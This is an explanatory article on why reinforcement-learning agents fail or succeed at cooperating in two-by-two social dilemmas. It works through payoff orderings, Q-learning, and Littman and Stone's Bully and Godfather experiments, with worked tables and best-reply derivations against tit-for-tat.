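# Why learning agents in social dilemmas can fail to cooperate: payoff ordering and opponent complexity

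## The payoffs, the learners and the kinds of opponent

In a social dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does, yet each participant has some reason not to cooperate. Pollution and the depletion of shared resources are the usual large-scale examples. Researchers in economics, biology and psychology have studied social dilemmas for decades through very small games, the best known being the prisoner's dilemma. Computer scientists have put learning programs, or *agents*, into the same games. An agent typically starts with no information about which move is good. In reinforcement learning, it makes a move, receives a numerical payoff, and shifts towards moves that have given high payoffs so far.

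Agents that learn in this way do not reliably cooperate. Some pairs settle into cooperation and others into mutual defection, and sometimes one agent keeps cooperating while the other profits from it. Much of the difference comes from the order and size of the payoffs and from how the other player responds to the learner. The literature, including *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017), calls the other player the "opponent" even when the two largely share interests.

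### The two-by-two game

Two players each choose, at the same moment, to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If the game looks the same from both sides, four numbers describe it completely. Each player gets *R*, the reward, when both cooperate, and *P*, the punishment, when both defect. When one player defects on a cooperator, the defector gets *T*, the temptation, and the cooperator gets *S*, the sucker's payoff. Here is the prisoner's dilemma that Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, use, with the learner's payoff first in each cell:

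| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learner cooperates | 3, 3 (R, R) | 0, 5 (S, T) |
| Learner defects | 5, 0 (T, S) | 1, 1 (P, P) |

Not every table of this shape is a social dilemma. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, list the conditions:

- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
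- R > S: mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats an even split between exploiting and being the sucker.
- T > R or P > S (or both): there is some reason to defect.

The condition 2R > T + S ensures that two players earn more by cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. If T were 8 in the table above, taking turns would earn them an average of 4 a round, more than the 3 they get from cooperating, and "cooperate" would no longer describe the best joint strategy.

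Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, quantify the reasons to defect. *Greed* is T − R, the gain from defecting on a cooperator. *Fear* is P − S, the loss a player avoids by defecting on a defector. In the table above, greed is 2 and fear is 1. Both terms refer only to differences between payoffs, and *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* explicitly sets aside any emotion the words suggest.

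### Four orderings of the payoffs

Littman and Stone hold R at 3 and P at 1 and change only T and S. This produces four games, with quite different behaviour making sense in each.

| Game | Order of payoffs | T, R, P, S | Greed | Fear | One-shot equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 3.5, 3, 1, 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | one defects, the other cooperates |
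| Assurance (stag hunt) | R > T > P > S | 2, 3, 1, 0 | −1 | 1 | both cooperate; both defect |
| Deadlock | R > S > P > T | 0, 3, 1, 2 | −3 | −1 | both cooperate |

The games' names and payoffs vary between papers. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call chicken the snowdrift game. Leibo and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, which halves the greed, and also estimate the four payoffs from trained agents in richer environments. In other texts, "deadlock" refers only to a game in which both players do best by defecting, but here it always means Littman and Stone's version.

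A *best reply* is the move, or mix of moves, that gives a player the highest payoff given what the opponent does. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection is therefore the best reply to either move, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Each player then gets 1, though both would get 3 if they cooperated.

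Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The best reply is the opposite of the opponent's move, since defecting against a cooperator yields 3.5 rather than 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 1.5 rather than 1. An opponent that can commit to defecting therefore has an advantage. In assurance, the best reply is to match the opponent's move, since cooperating with a cooperator yields 3 rather than 2, and defecting against a defector yields 1 rather than 0. Nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator, so the only reason to defect is doubt that the opponent will cooperate.

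In Deadlock, neither greed nor fear gives a player a reason to defect. Cooperating yields a payoff of 3 rather than 0 against a cooperator and 2 rather than 1 against a defector, so the game is not a social dilemma. It serves as a control because a learner's failure to cooperate here comes from the learning rather than the incentives.

All of this supposes a known move on the other side, whereas a learner usually faces an opponent that cooperates some of the time. Say that it cooperates with probability *q* regardless of what the learner does. Then the average gain from defecting instead of cooperating is

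$$q\,(T-R) + (1-q)\,(P-S) \;=\; q\cdot\text{greed} + (1-q)\cdot\text{fear}.$$

In the prisoner's dilemma this comes to 1 + q, which is positive for every q. In deadlock it is −1 − 2q, which is always negative. In chicken it is q − ½, so defection is the better reply only if the opponent cooperates more than half the time. In assurance it is 1 − 2q, so defection is the better reply only if the opponent cooperates less than half the time. When q is one half, the two moves have the same expected payoff, which gives both chicken and assurance an extra equilibrium in which each player randomises evenly. The size of the payoffs matters as well as their order. With T at 2.5 instead of 2, the game is still assurance, but cooperation is the better reply only if the opponent cooperates more than two-thirds of the time.

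### Playing the same game many times

An agent can only learn by playing many rounds, which lets the opponent respond to what the learner did earlier. The clause "regardless of what the learner does" may then be false, in which case the calculation above no longer holds.

An agent compares streams of payoffs using a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. It multiplies a payoff one round later by γ, a payoff two rounds later by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in every round forever has a total value of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, and a payoff of 1 in every round has a total value of 10. With γ = 0, only the current round counts.

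Some fixed rules for repeated play come up again and again. *Always defect* needs no explanation. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move; it won a well-known computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised. *Win-stay, lose-shift*, or Pavlov, cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. All of them are *memory-one strategies*, meaning rules that give a chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. Here every chance is 0 or 1:

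| Last round (own move, opponent's move) | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C, C | D | C | C |
| C, D | D | D | D |
| D, C | D | C | D |
| D, D | D | D | C |

The bottom row makes a large practical difference. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat loses one round and then always defects, while win-stay, lose-shift returns to cooperating after each mutual defection, so the defector earns T every second round.

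Repeating the game also adds equilibria. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players who always defect are still in equilibrium, since neither can gain by cooperating with a defector. Two players who both use tit-for-tat are also in equilibrium if the discount factor is high enough. More generally, under a family of results called the *folk theorems*, almost any achievable pair of average payoffs can arise in some equilibrium if the players are patient enough and each gets more than its *security level*. A player's security level is the amount it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does, which is 1 in this prisoner's dilemma.

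So equilibrium analysis gives very little guidance about where two learners will finish, because it allows permanent cooperation, permanent defection and many outcomes in between. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that choosing among several equilibria is hard even in a one-shot game. Learners are also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium of the repeated game, because, as Littman and Stone point out, it is difficult to compute a best reply to an opponent whose strategy is a learning algorithm. To find out what happens, one has to run the learners or analyse the learning rule.

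### Two kinds of learner

Q-learning, which dates from work by Watkins in 1989, keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) is the total discounted payoff that the agent expects if it makes move *a* in state *s* and plays as well as it can from then on. The *state* is whatever information the agent conditions its move on, for instance the moves of the last round. Suppose that the agent makes move *a* in state *s*, receives the payoff *r* and arrives in state *s′*. It then changes one entry:

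$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate of the move's value and a new one based on the latest round. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the agent closes. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) explain in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that a small α retains more past experience and a large γ gives future payoffs more weight.

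Suppose an agent with a single state, and therefore no memory, plays the prisoner's dilemma above with Littman and Stone's settings, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. It currently estimates the value of cooperating at 20 and of defecting at 19.8. It tries defecting, the opponent cooperates, and it receives 5. The update target is 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 23, so the estimate for defecting becomes 19.8 + 0.1 × (23 − 19.8) = 20.12, which is now higher than the estimate for cooperating. If the opponent retaliates in the next round, only that round's payoff is affected, and the agent attributes it to the move it makes in that round rather than to the earlier defection.

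For an agent with a single state, the future term is the same for both moves. Against an opponent that cooperates at a fixed rate q, the agent's estimates for the two moves settle around values that differ by the gain from defecting worked out earlier, q · greed + (1 − q) · fear. The discount factor does not affect this difference, so making the agent more patient does not make it more cooperative towards this opponent.

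A Q-learner also has to keep trying moves that currently look worse, in case its estimates are wrong. The common method, *epsilon-greedy exploration*, is to pick a move at random with a small probability ε and otherwise pick the move with the highest estimate. With ε = 0.1 and two moves, the agent makes the lower-ranked move 5% of the time. "Greedy" here means taking the highest estimate and is unrelated to greed as T − R.

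Policy-gradient methods adjust the probability of each move directly instead of ranking moves by estimated value. The learners of Baumann and colleagues, for example, have a single parameter θ that sets the probability of cooperating to e^θ/(1 + e^θ), and each update changes θ slightly in the direction that raises the expected payoff. In a single round against an opponent that cooperates with probability q, the update makes defection more likely exactly when q · greed + (1 − q) · fear is positive, which is the quantity the memoryless Q-learner also responds to.

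### What happens when the opponent changes

Both methods treat the opponent as a fixed part of the environment. The proof that Q-learning converges to the correct values assumes that the payoffs and the transitions between states never change (and that the agent keeps trying every move in every state). Policy gradient computes the slope of the expected payoff while holding the opponent's behaviour constant. An agent that improves its own payoff under this assumption is called a *naive learner*.

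Hernandez-Leal and colleagues give an example in which the assumption fails. An opponent in the prisoner's dilemma at first cooperates at random a quarter of the time. With the payoffs above, defecting against it earns 2 a round on average and cooperating earns 0.75, so the learner learns to defect. Then the opponent switches to tit-for-tat. Constant defection now earns 1 a round, while steady cooperation would earn 3, but the learner's estimates are still based on the opponent's earlier strategy.

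When both players learn, each player's behaviour keeps shifting a little, partly in response to the other's shifts, so there need not be one clean switch of this kind. Each learner also averages over experience that is already somewhat out of date. Leibo and colleagues write that the other player's learning "shows up as a non-stationary environment". This removes the guarantee, but the learner need not do badly. Littman and Stone remark that Q-learning often performs well in settings that violate its assumptions.

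### Ranking opponents, and the learner's own memory

How badly the assumption fails depends on *opponent complexity*: how much the opponent's behaviour depends on the learner.

| The opponent's behaviour depends on | Example | What a naive learner faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing the learner does | always defect; cooperating at random | fixed average payoffs for each move |
| the learner's recent moves | tit-for-tat; win-stay, lose-shift | a fixed rule under which a move now affects payoffs later |
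| the learner's moves, through learning | another Q-learner | payoffs that drift as the opponent learns |
| the learner's expected learning | a learning-aware agent | payoffs that the opponent steers in order to change what the learner learns |

A *learning-aware agent* accounts for how its behaviour changes what the other player learns. A *reactive opponent* bases its next move on the learner's last move. A *greedy opponent* chooses the move with the highest payoff for itself and does not reward or punish the learner's past moves. The clearest example is an opponent that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma.

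Hernandez-Leal and colleagues instead sort opponents by whether they adapt not at all, slowly or abruptly, and learning algorithms into five levels, from those that ignore changes in the opponent to those that model an opponent which is itself modelling them. Their scheme groups always defect with tit-for-tat, because both follow a fixed rule. For social dilemmas it seems worth separating them, because in the prisoner's dilemma the best reply to always defect is to defect for ever, while a patient player's best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate. The example also shows that a more complex opponent is not necessarily worse to play against.

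The learner's memory also affects whether it cooperates. Littman and Stone compare Q0, a Q-learner with a single state, with Q1, whose state is its own previous move. Tit-for-tat copies the learner's previous move, so Q1's state determines what tit-for-tat will do next, and Q1's table can record that defecting leads to a state with poor payoffs. Q0 faces the same opponent and the same payoffs, but its table cannot connect a bad round with the defection that caused it, so the opponent's cooperation appears to come and go for no reason. A learner may therefore fail to cooperate with a reactive opponent even when the incentives favor cooperation, because it cannot represent them.

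### Cooperation, defection and exploitation

*Cooperation* means that both players cooperate in nearly every round and average close to R. Exploration keeps their average a little below R. For example, two agents that each defect by accident 5% of the time, and otherwise cooperate, average about 2.95 in this prisoner's dilemma. *Defection* means that both defect in nearly every round and average close to P. *Exploitation* is a lasting outcome in which one agent earns more than R at the other's expense. An average over many runs may not describe any single pair. In assurance, an average of 2 could come from half the pairs cooperating at 3 and half defecting at 1.

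The payoff order limits which failures are possible. In assurance, no payoff exceeds R, so exploitation cannot occur and the danger is that both players defect. In chicken, exploitation is an equilibrium of the one-shot game, where the exploited player gets 1.5 and would get only 1 by defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma, a constant defector cannot exploit a competent learner for long, because the learner can always defect and get 1 instead of 0. To average more than 3 a round, an opponent has to cooperate often enough to keep the learner cooperating. For example, if the opponent cooperates every second round while the learner always cooperates, the opponent averages 4 and the learner 1.5, which is still better for the learner than mutual defection.

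## Q-learners against a stubborn and a threatening opponent in four games

Littman and Stone designed two opponents on the assumption that the other player would be a learner, and ran both against Q-learners in deadlock, assurance, the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. The US Federal Communications Commission's radio spectrum auctions motivated the work. Bidders in these auctions may not negotiate openly, but they can threaten each other through their bids. *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games* gives an example in which bidder A is winning licence 37 for $1 million and competing with bidder B for licence 63. B simultaneously bids $1.1 million for licence 37 and $13,000,037 for licence 63. A can work out from the last two digits of the second bid why B has bid on licence 37.

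A threat like this works only if the learner can connect the punishment with its own earlier actions. Several of the results below depend on whether the learner has enough memory to do that.

### Two followers and two leaders

In Littman and Stone's terms, a *follower* is an agent that learns a best reply, and a *leader* is one that chooses its behaviour with the follower's adaptation in mind. The followers are Q0, which has no memory, and Q1, which remembers its own last move. The leaders, Bully and Godfather, do not learn.

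*Bully* makes the same move in every round. Write M₁(i, j) for the leader's payoff and M₂(i, j) for the follower's when the leader plays i and the follower plays j. Bully plays

$$i^* = \arg\max_i M_1\big(i,\, j^*(i)\big), \qquad j^*(i) = \arg\max_j M_2(i, j).$$

Bully works out the follower's best reply to each of its own moves, then picks the move that gives Bully the highest payoff after that reply. In chicken, Bully defects, because the follower's best reply is then to cooperate, which gives Bully 3.5. If Bully cooperated, the follower's best reply would be to defect, and Bully would get only 1.5. Economists call such a player a *Stackelberg leader*. Bully is also a greedy opponent in the sense defined earlier.

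*Godfather* looks for a pair of moves that gives both players more than their security levels. It opens with its half of that pair and repeats it after any round in which the opponent played the other half. After any other round, it plays the move that holds the opponent to its security level. In all four games the pair is mutual cooperation and the punishing move is defection, so Godfather behaves exactly like tit-for-tat. The general definition matters because it specifies the move even in games where punishing lowers Godfather's own payoff. In chicken, Godfather punishes a defector even though it earns only 1 by doing so and would earn 1.5 by giving in.

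### The set-up and how to read the results

Littman and Stone ran each pairing 100 times. Each run lasted 30,000 rounds, and they recorded the average payoff over the last 5,000. The learners had a discount factor of 0.9 and learning and exploration rates of 0.1. The exploration rate never declined, so a learner still made its lower-ranked move in about 5% of rounds at the end.

The table gives the mean payoff of the player named in the first column over the 100 runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

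| Payoff of | Playing against | Deadlock | Assurance | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q0 | Q0 | 2.804 (0.008) | 1.431 (0.760) | 1.179 (0.115) | 2.452 (0.703) |
| Q0 | Q1 | 2.805 (0.009) | 1.927 (0.886) | 1.169 (0.038) | 2.391 (0.443) |
| Q1 | Q0 | 2.805 (0.009) | 1.537 (0.813) | 1.156 (0.028) | 2.535 (0.527) |
| Q1 | Q1 | 2.803 (0.010) | 1.662 (0.846) | 1.204 (0.085) | 2.868 (0.015) |
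| Bully | Q0 | 2.950 (0.003) | 2.850 (0.009) | 1.202 (0.011) | 3.375 (0.007) |
| Bully | Q1 | 2.950 (0.003) | 2.850 (0.009) | 1.198 (0.010) | 3.374 (0.007) |
| Godfather | Q0 | 2.808 (0.011) | 1.387 (0.683) | 1.383 (0.324) | 2.849 (0.010) |
| Godfather | Q1 | 2.805 (0.012) | 2.805 (0.010) | 2.947 (0.004) | 2.948 (0.004) |

The entries in Littman and Stone's tables are the opponent's payoffs, though they are easy to misread as the learner's because the learners are listed down the side. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, Bully always defects, and a learner that has adapted to it also defects, except in the 5% of rounds in which it cooperates by accident. Bully then earns 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.20, which matches the table, while the learner earns 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95.

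Exploration also changes the average payoff from full cooperation. If two players each cooperate in 95% of rounds, independently of each other, their average payoff is 0.9025 R + 0.0475 (T + S) + 0.0025 P. This is 2.805 in deadlock and assurance, and about 2.948 in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. The same figures hold when Godfather plays a learner that cooperates in 95% of rounds, because Godfather copies each accidental defection one round later. If two players each defect in 95% of rounds, the average is about 1.00 in assurance and 1.15 in the prisoner's dilemma.

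### What Bully does to a learner

| Game | Bully's move | Learner's usual move | Bully earns | Learner earns (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadlock | cooperate | cooperate | 2.95 | 2.85 |
| Assurance | cooperate | cooperate | 2.85 | 2.95 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | defect | defect | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Chicken | defect | cooperate | 3.37 | 1.475 |

The same rule for choosing a move leads to cooperation in assurance, mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and exploitation of the learner in chicken. In chicken the learner gets 0.95 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.475, less than half of what Bully earns.

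Q0 and Q1 both learn the best reply to Bully in all four games. Bully never changes its move, and Q-learning has a convergence guarantee against such opponents. When Bully cooperates, the learner's gain from defecting is greed, which is −1 in assurance. When Bully defects, the gain is fear, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and −0.5 in chicken. The learner cooperates in chicken because cooperating yields 1.5 and defecting yields only 1. A better learning algorithm of the same kind would learn the same replies, perhaps sooner.

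In the assurance game, Bully is the best partner a learner could have. Bully cooperates because doing so serves its own interest, and it never changes its action, so the learner can be sure what it will do.

In Chicken, by contrast, a player gains by seeming unable to learn. If an agent can convince its opponent that it will always defect, the opponent eventually cooperates. Littman and Stone point out that two clever agents would each try to put off learning longer than the other, which is another game of chicken. Two Bullies would defect against each other forever and get 1 each.

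### Learners paired with each other and with Godfather

In deadlock, every pair of learners averages about 2.80, which is consistent with full cooperation apart from some exploration. Q0 and Q1 can therefore learn to cooperate under these settings when the incentives clearly favor cooperation.

Assurance is harder for them. Two Q0 learners average 1.431 with a standard deviation of 0.760. If each run ends either in steady cooperation at 2.805 or in steady defection at about 1.00, that average means cooperation in about 24 runs out of 100. The standard deviation should then be about 0.77, very close to the reported one. By the same calculation, two Q1 learners cooperate in about 36 runs out of 100.

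The averages suggest that the learners are biased towards one outcome, although Littman and Stone write that they show no particular bias. Unbiased pairs of Q0 would average about 1.9. A likely reason for the bias is that cooperation pays 3 or 0 in assurance while defection pays 2 or 1. Both average 1.5 against an opponent that moves at random, but a learner that gets a few zeros early may drop cooperation before its partner has settled. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because the entries 1.537 and 1.927 describe the same pairing, Q0 with Q1, seen from its two sides. Both players should earn nearly the same in assurance, but the gap is about three standard errors, and Littman and Stone do not comment on it.

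The probability of cooperation depends on the size of T. As T falls below 2, defecting earns less against a random opponent and learners find mutual cooperation more easily, while a higher T makes it harder to find.

In the prisoner's dilemma, every pair of learners ends up close to mutual defection, with averages between 1.156 and 1.204. Remembering its own last move does not help Q1, because that memory is useful only if the opponent reacts to the move.

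Godfather does react, and with Q1 it averages 2.947 with a standard deviation of only 0.004, which means full cooperation in essentially every run. Q1 earns the same amount, because against tit-for-tat the two players get T equally often, give or take one round. Once Q1 has cooperated, continuing to cooperate earns it 3 in every round, for a discounted total of 30. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation earns it 5, then 0, then 3 in every later round, for a total of 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3. The difference is small, but Q1 can learn it because, according to Stone and Littman, Q1 detects a punished action by the lower payoff in the following round.

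Q0 cannot connect a punishment with the defection that caused it, and Godfather averages only 1.383 against it, with a standard deviation of 0.324. According to Stone and Littman, Godfather lures Q0 into cooperating for short periods. The pair would produce this average if both cooperated about an eighth of the time and both defected the rest.

The two learners differ in the same way in Assurance, where Godfather gets 2.805 with Q1 and 1.387 with Q0. Q0 therefore does no better with a partner that makes threats than with another Q0. Of all the pairings in the experiment, only Godfather with Q1 settled on mutual cooperation in every game.

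### Unexpected cooperation in chicken

Most pairs of learners in chicken end in one of the two equilibria where one player defects and the other cooperates. Two Q0 learners average 2.452, close to the 2.4525 expected with exploration if chance decides which of them defects.

Two other pairings surprised Littman and Stone. Two Q1 learners average 2.868, and Godfather averages 2.849 with Q0, both with very small standard deviations. Full cooperation would give 2.948, so the players must be cooperating most of the time. Yet Q1 remembers only its own last move, so it cannot punish an opponent for defecting, and Q0 cannot learn from punishment.

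A preliminary investigation found that the learner cycles between cooperation and defection. It cooperates for a while, then tries defection, which works well at first because the other player is still cooperating. The other player soon adapts or punishes, the learner's payoff falls, and the learner goes back to cooperating. It cannot record why defection went badly, so it tries again after a few dozen rounds. The last 5,000 rounds of a run contain about a hundred of these cycles, which would explain why all the runs have nearly the same average.

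The payoffs may explain why Q0 recovers in chicken but not in the prisoner's dilemma, even though Godfather plays the same way in both. For Q0, the two moves differ only in their payoffs for the current round, so which one is better depends on greed while Godfather is cooperating and on fear while Godfather is defecting.

| Game | Better for Q0 while Godfather cooperates | Better for Q0 while Godfather defects | Godfather's average with Q0 |
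| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadlock | cooperate (greed −3) | cooperate (fear −1) | 2.808 |
| Assurance | cooperate (greed −1) | defect (fear 1) | 1.387, high variance |
| Prisoner's dilemma | defect (greed 2) | defect (fear 1) | 1.383, high variance |
| Chicken | defect (greed 0.5) | cooperate (fear −0.5) | 2.849 |

In assurance, whichever action Q0 is already playing keeps giving it the higher payoff, so the early rounds decide the outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, Q0 gets 0 instead of 1 in its first round back to cooperating, before Godfather cooperates again, and it cannot foresee the later gain. In chicken, the first round back gives 1.5 instead of 1, so returning to cooperation benefits Q0 immediately. Lapses into defection should also be short, since defecting gives 3.5 once and then 1, whereas exploration leads a cooperating Q0 to try defecting only about once in 20 rounds.

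This reasoning applies to Q0 and Godfather. It is less clear why two Q1 learners escape the lopsided equilibria when two Q0 learners, or a Q0 learner paired with a Q1 learner, do not. The cycle describes the Q1 pair's behavior but doesn't explain why only that pair behaves this way.

### Limits of the experiment

The experiment used one payoff table per game and one setting of the learning parameters. Constant exploration may matter a lot. Crandall and Goodrich (2005), in *Learning to Compete, Compromise, and Cooperate in Repeated General-Sum Games*, ran Q-learners with the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs and found that a learner whose exploration died out did better in self-play than one that kept exploring in 10% of rounds. Their learners used both players' last moves as the state, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

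Littman and Stone also report payoffs, not moves, so the frequencies of cooperation given here are reconstructions. The leaders have a large advantage in information, since the followers start with none. Bully needs the follower's payoffs to predict the follower's reply, and Godfather needs them to work out what the follower will accept and what will hurt it.

Q1 succeeds with Godfather partly because it remembers exactly the one thing that Godfather responds to. Against win-stay, lose-shift, which responds to both players' last moves, Q1 would remember only half of what it needs.

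Every leader in the tables faces a follower. Two Godfathers would cooperate, but leaders can do badly against each other because each expects the other to adapt. Littman and Stone admit that an agent facing an unknown opponent has no clear way to choose whether to lead or follow. They suggest that an agent might even benefit from persuading a leader that the agent is too limited to be worth threatening.

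### How much more a leader could gain

Bully commits to a single move, and Godfather's results show that this can be a poor choice. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2024) lets the leader commit to a whole algorithm, which may react to the history of play. The paper shows that in the prisoner's dilemma the best such commitment differs from repeating the one-shot Stackelberg move, which is to defect. Its method computes the best mix of outcomes a leader can get from a rational follower and turns it into a script for both players. The script puts the follower's worst rounds first and its best rounds last, backed by a threat, so the follower always has something to lose by leaving early. The analysis assumes that the follower computes its best reply to the leader's algorithm, a problem the paper proves to be computationally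 hard in general. A Q-learner might well fail to find that reply.

A player also leads only if the follower can see the policy it has committed to, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) emphasises. In Littman and Stone's experiment, the learners have to infer the commitment from their payoffs, and they have plenty of time to do so in the 25,000 rounds before measurement begins. An agent that meets its opponent only a few times would not have this opportunity.

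Littman and Stone suspected that a more devious strategy could score higher than tit-for-tat against Q0 in the prisoner's dilemma. It would teach Q0 to cooperate, exploit it for several rounds, and return to teaching before Q0 had fully adapted. They did not build it because it requires detailed knowledge of Q0's learning rule and parameters. *Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) assumes that the opponent has this knowledge. The learner in that paper is memoryless like Q0, but it ignores future payoffs and chooses moves with probabilities that depend smoothly on its payoff estimates.

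The learner's behaviour depends only on its current estimates, which an opponent can track exactly if it knows the update rule and the payoffs and sees every move. The opponent can then treat the estimates as the state of a single-agent decision problem, in which its own moves push them up or down, and solve for the plan with the highest discounted payoff. Because the estimates vary continuously, Arslantas and colleagues replace them with a finite grid and prove a bound on the resulting error that is proportional to the grid spacing. In the terms used earlier, this opponent's behaviour depends on the learner's expected learning, which puts it well above Bully and Godfather in complexity. Arslantas and colleagues observe that this steering can also benefit the learner if the two players' interests are close enough.

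A leader that doesn't know its opponent's payoffs has a much harder task. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) considers a leader that must infer those payoffs by watching its opponent learn. Even finding the best long-run strategy against such learners is NP-hard in general games, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

### Combining the roles in one algorithm

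Littman and Stone suggested mixing leader-like and follower-like behaviour according to what the opponent does. Powers and Shoham built an algorithm along these lines in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*. It starts with a version of Bully that may randomise. It then switches to a best reply if the opponent appears to ignore it, keeps bullying if the opponent gives in, and otherwise replies to the opponent's recent play. Whenever its payoffs drop below the security level, it switches to the safest strategy. In a tournament over a wide range of games, Bully did well against learners but finished near the bottom in self-play. The combined algorithm did well against nearly everything, but it always yielded to the randomising Bully, giving up the better outcome in games like chicken.

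A later algorithm, in *Non-myopic learning in repeated stochastic games* (2014), also chooses from a set of leader and follower strategies, an idea the paper traces to Littman and Stone. Its leader strategies resemble Godfather. Each plays its part of a target solution as long as the other player does, and retaliates against deviation enough to make it unprofitable.

Crandall and Goodrich's M-Qubed, short for "Max or Minimax Q-learning", is designed to get similar results with a single Q-learner. It observes its own payoffs and both players' moves, but not the other player's payoffs. Its state is the pair of moves in the last round, so it has more memory than Q1. *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (2011) describes three tendencies it has to balance.

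The first is best reply, in which M-Qubed normally makes the move with the highest estimate, as long as that estimate exceeds what playing safe would guarantee.

To be cautious, M-Qubed keeps a running total of how far its payoffs have fallen short of the security level. It also has a rule to play safe once this loss reaches a fixed tolerance. The probability that it follows the rule is the tenth power of the ratio of loss to tolerance, which is only about 0.1% at half the tolerance but climbs steeply as the loss nears the limit. Once the loss reaches the tolerance, M-Qubed plays its safest strategy forever. Crandall and Goodrich prove that its long-run average payoff therefore cannot fall below the security level against any opponent.

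M-Qubed is optimistic because it sets its starting estimates to the highest total it could earn. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used here and a discount factor of 0.95, every estimate starts at 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100. The estimates then fall with experience. Permanent mutual defection is worth 20 and permanent mutual cooperation 60, so a pair of M-Qubed agents that tries defection earns less than it estimated and keeps trying other actions until it reaches cooperation and the estimates stop falling.

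M-Qubed's optimism addresses a problem learners have in the assurance game, which Crandall and Goodrich call *action shadowing*. A learner's estimate for a move stays low because of the move's bad outcomes, even though the move also leads to the best one. In their experiments, M-Qubed learned mutual cooperation with itself in the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and a stag hunt. When they removed one feature at a time, removing optimism reduced cooperation in self-play the most.

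M-Qubed can cooperate with a copy of itself, but it still needs partners that can cooperate too, and its results against other algorithms were more modest. Crandall and Goodrich entered it in tournaments with 16 other learning algorithms, and it had the highest average payoff over twelve games. It also won the prisoner's dilemma round robin, with an average of 0.301. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 divided by five, so this score corresponds to about 1.5, much nearer to the 1 for mutual defection than to the 3 for mutual cooperation.

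M-Qubed did worst in games where an agent can profit by insisting on its own preferred outcome, and it came eighth in chicken. Its guarantee gives no protection in that game, because the security level in Littman and Stone's version is 1.5, which is also what a learner gets by giving way to Bully in every round.

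## When a reciprocating opponent makes cooperation pay

Godfather, which plays tit-for-tat in these games, got Q1 to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma when Q1's discount factor was 0.9. Godfather would have failed with a much lower discount factor, because the punishment for a defection comes a round later than the gain. The four payoffs determine how high a learner's discount factor must be for it to cooperate.

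### The best reply to tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the learner's last one, so the learner is always in one of two situations: tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, or it is about to defect. A best reply needs only one fixed move for each situation. Since tit-for-tat opens by cooperating, this leaves three courses of play. The learner can always cooperate, always defect, or alternate, which means defecting when tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and cooperating when it is about to defect. The discounted totals are

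$$V_{\text{cooperate}} = \frac{R}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V_{\text{defect}} = T + \frac{\gamma P}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V_{\text{alternate}} = \frac{T+\gamma S}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

An alternating learner earns T, S, T, S and so on, which is why its total has γ² in the denominator.

Cooperating beats always defecting when R > (1 − γ)T + γP, and it beats alternating when (1 + γ)R > T + γS. Solving each for γ gives

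$$\gamma > \frac{T-R}{T-P} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \gamma > \frac{T-R}{R-S},$$

and cooperation is the best reply only if both hold. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 the thresholds are 1/2 and 2/3. Alternating beats always defecting when γ > (P − S)/(T − P), which is 1/4 here. So the best reply to tit-for-tat is to defect if γ is below 1/4, to alternate if it is between 1/4 and 2/3, and to cooperate if it is above 2/3.

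| Discount factor | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate | Best reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 5.21 | defect |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.67 | alternate |
| 0.7 | 10.00 | 7.33 | 9.80 | cooperate |
| 0.9 | 30.00 | 14.00 | 26.32 | cooperate |

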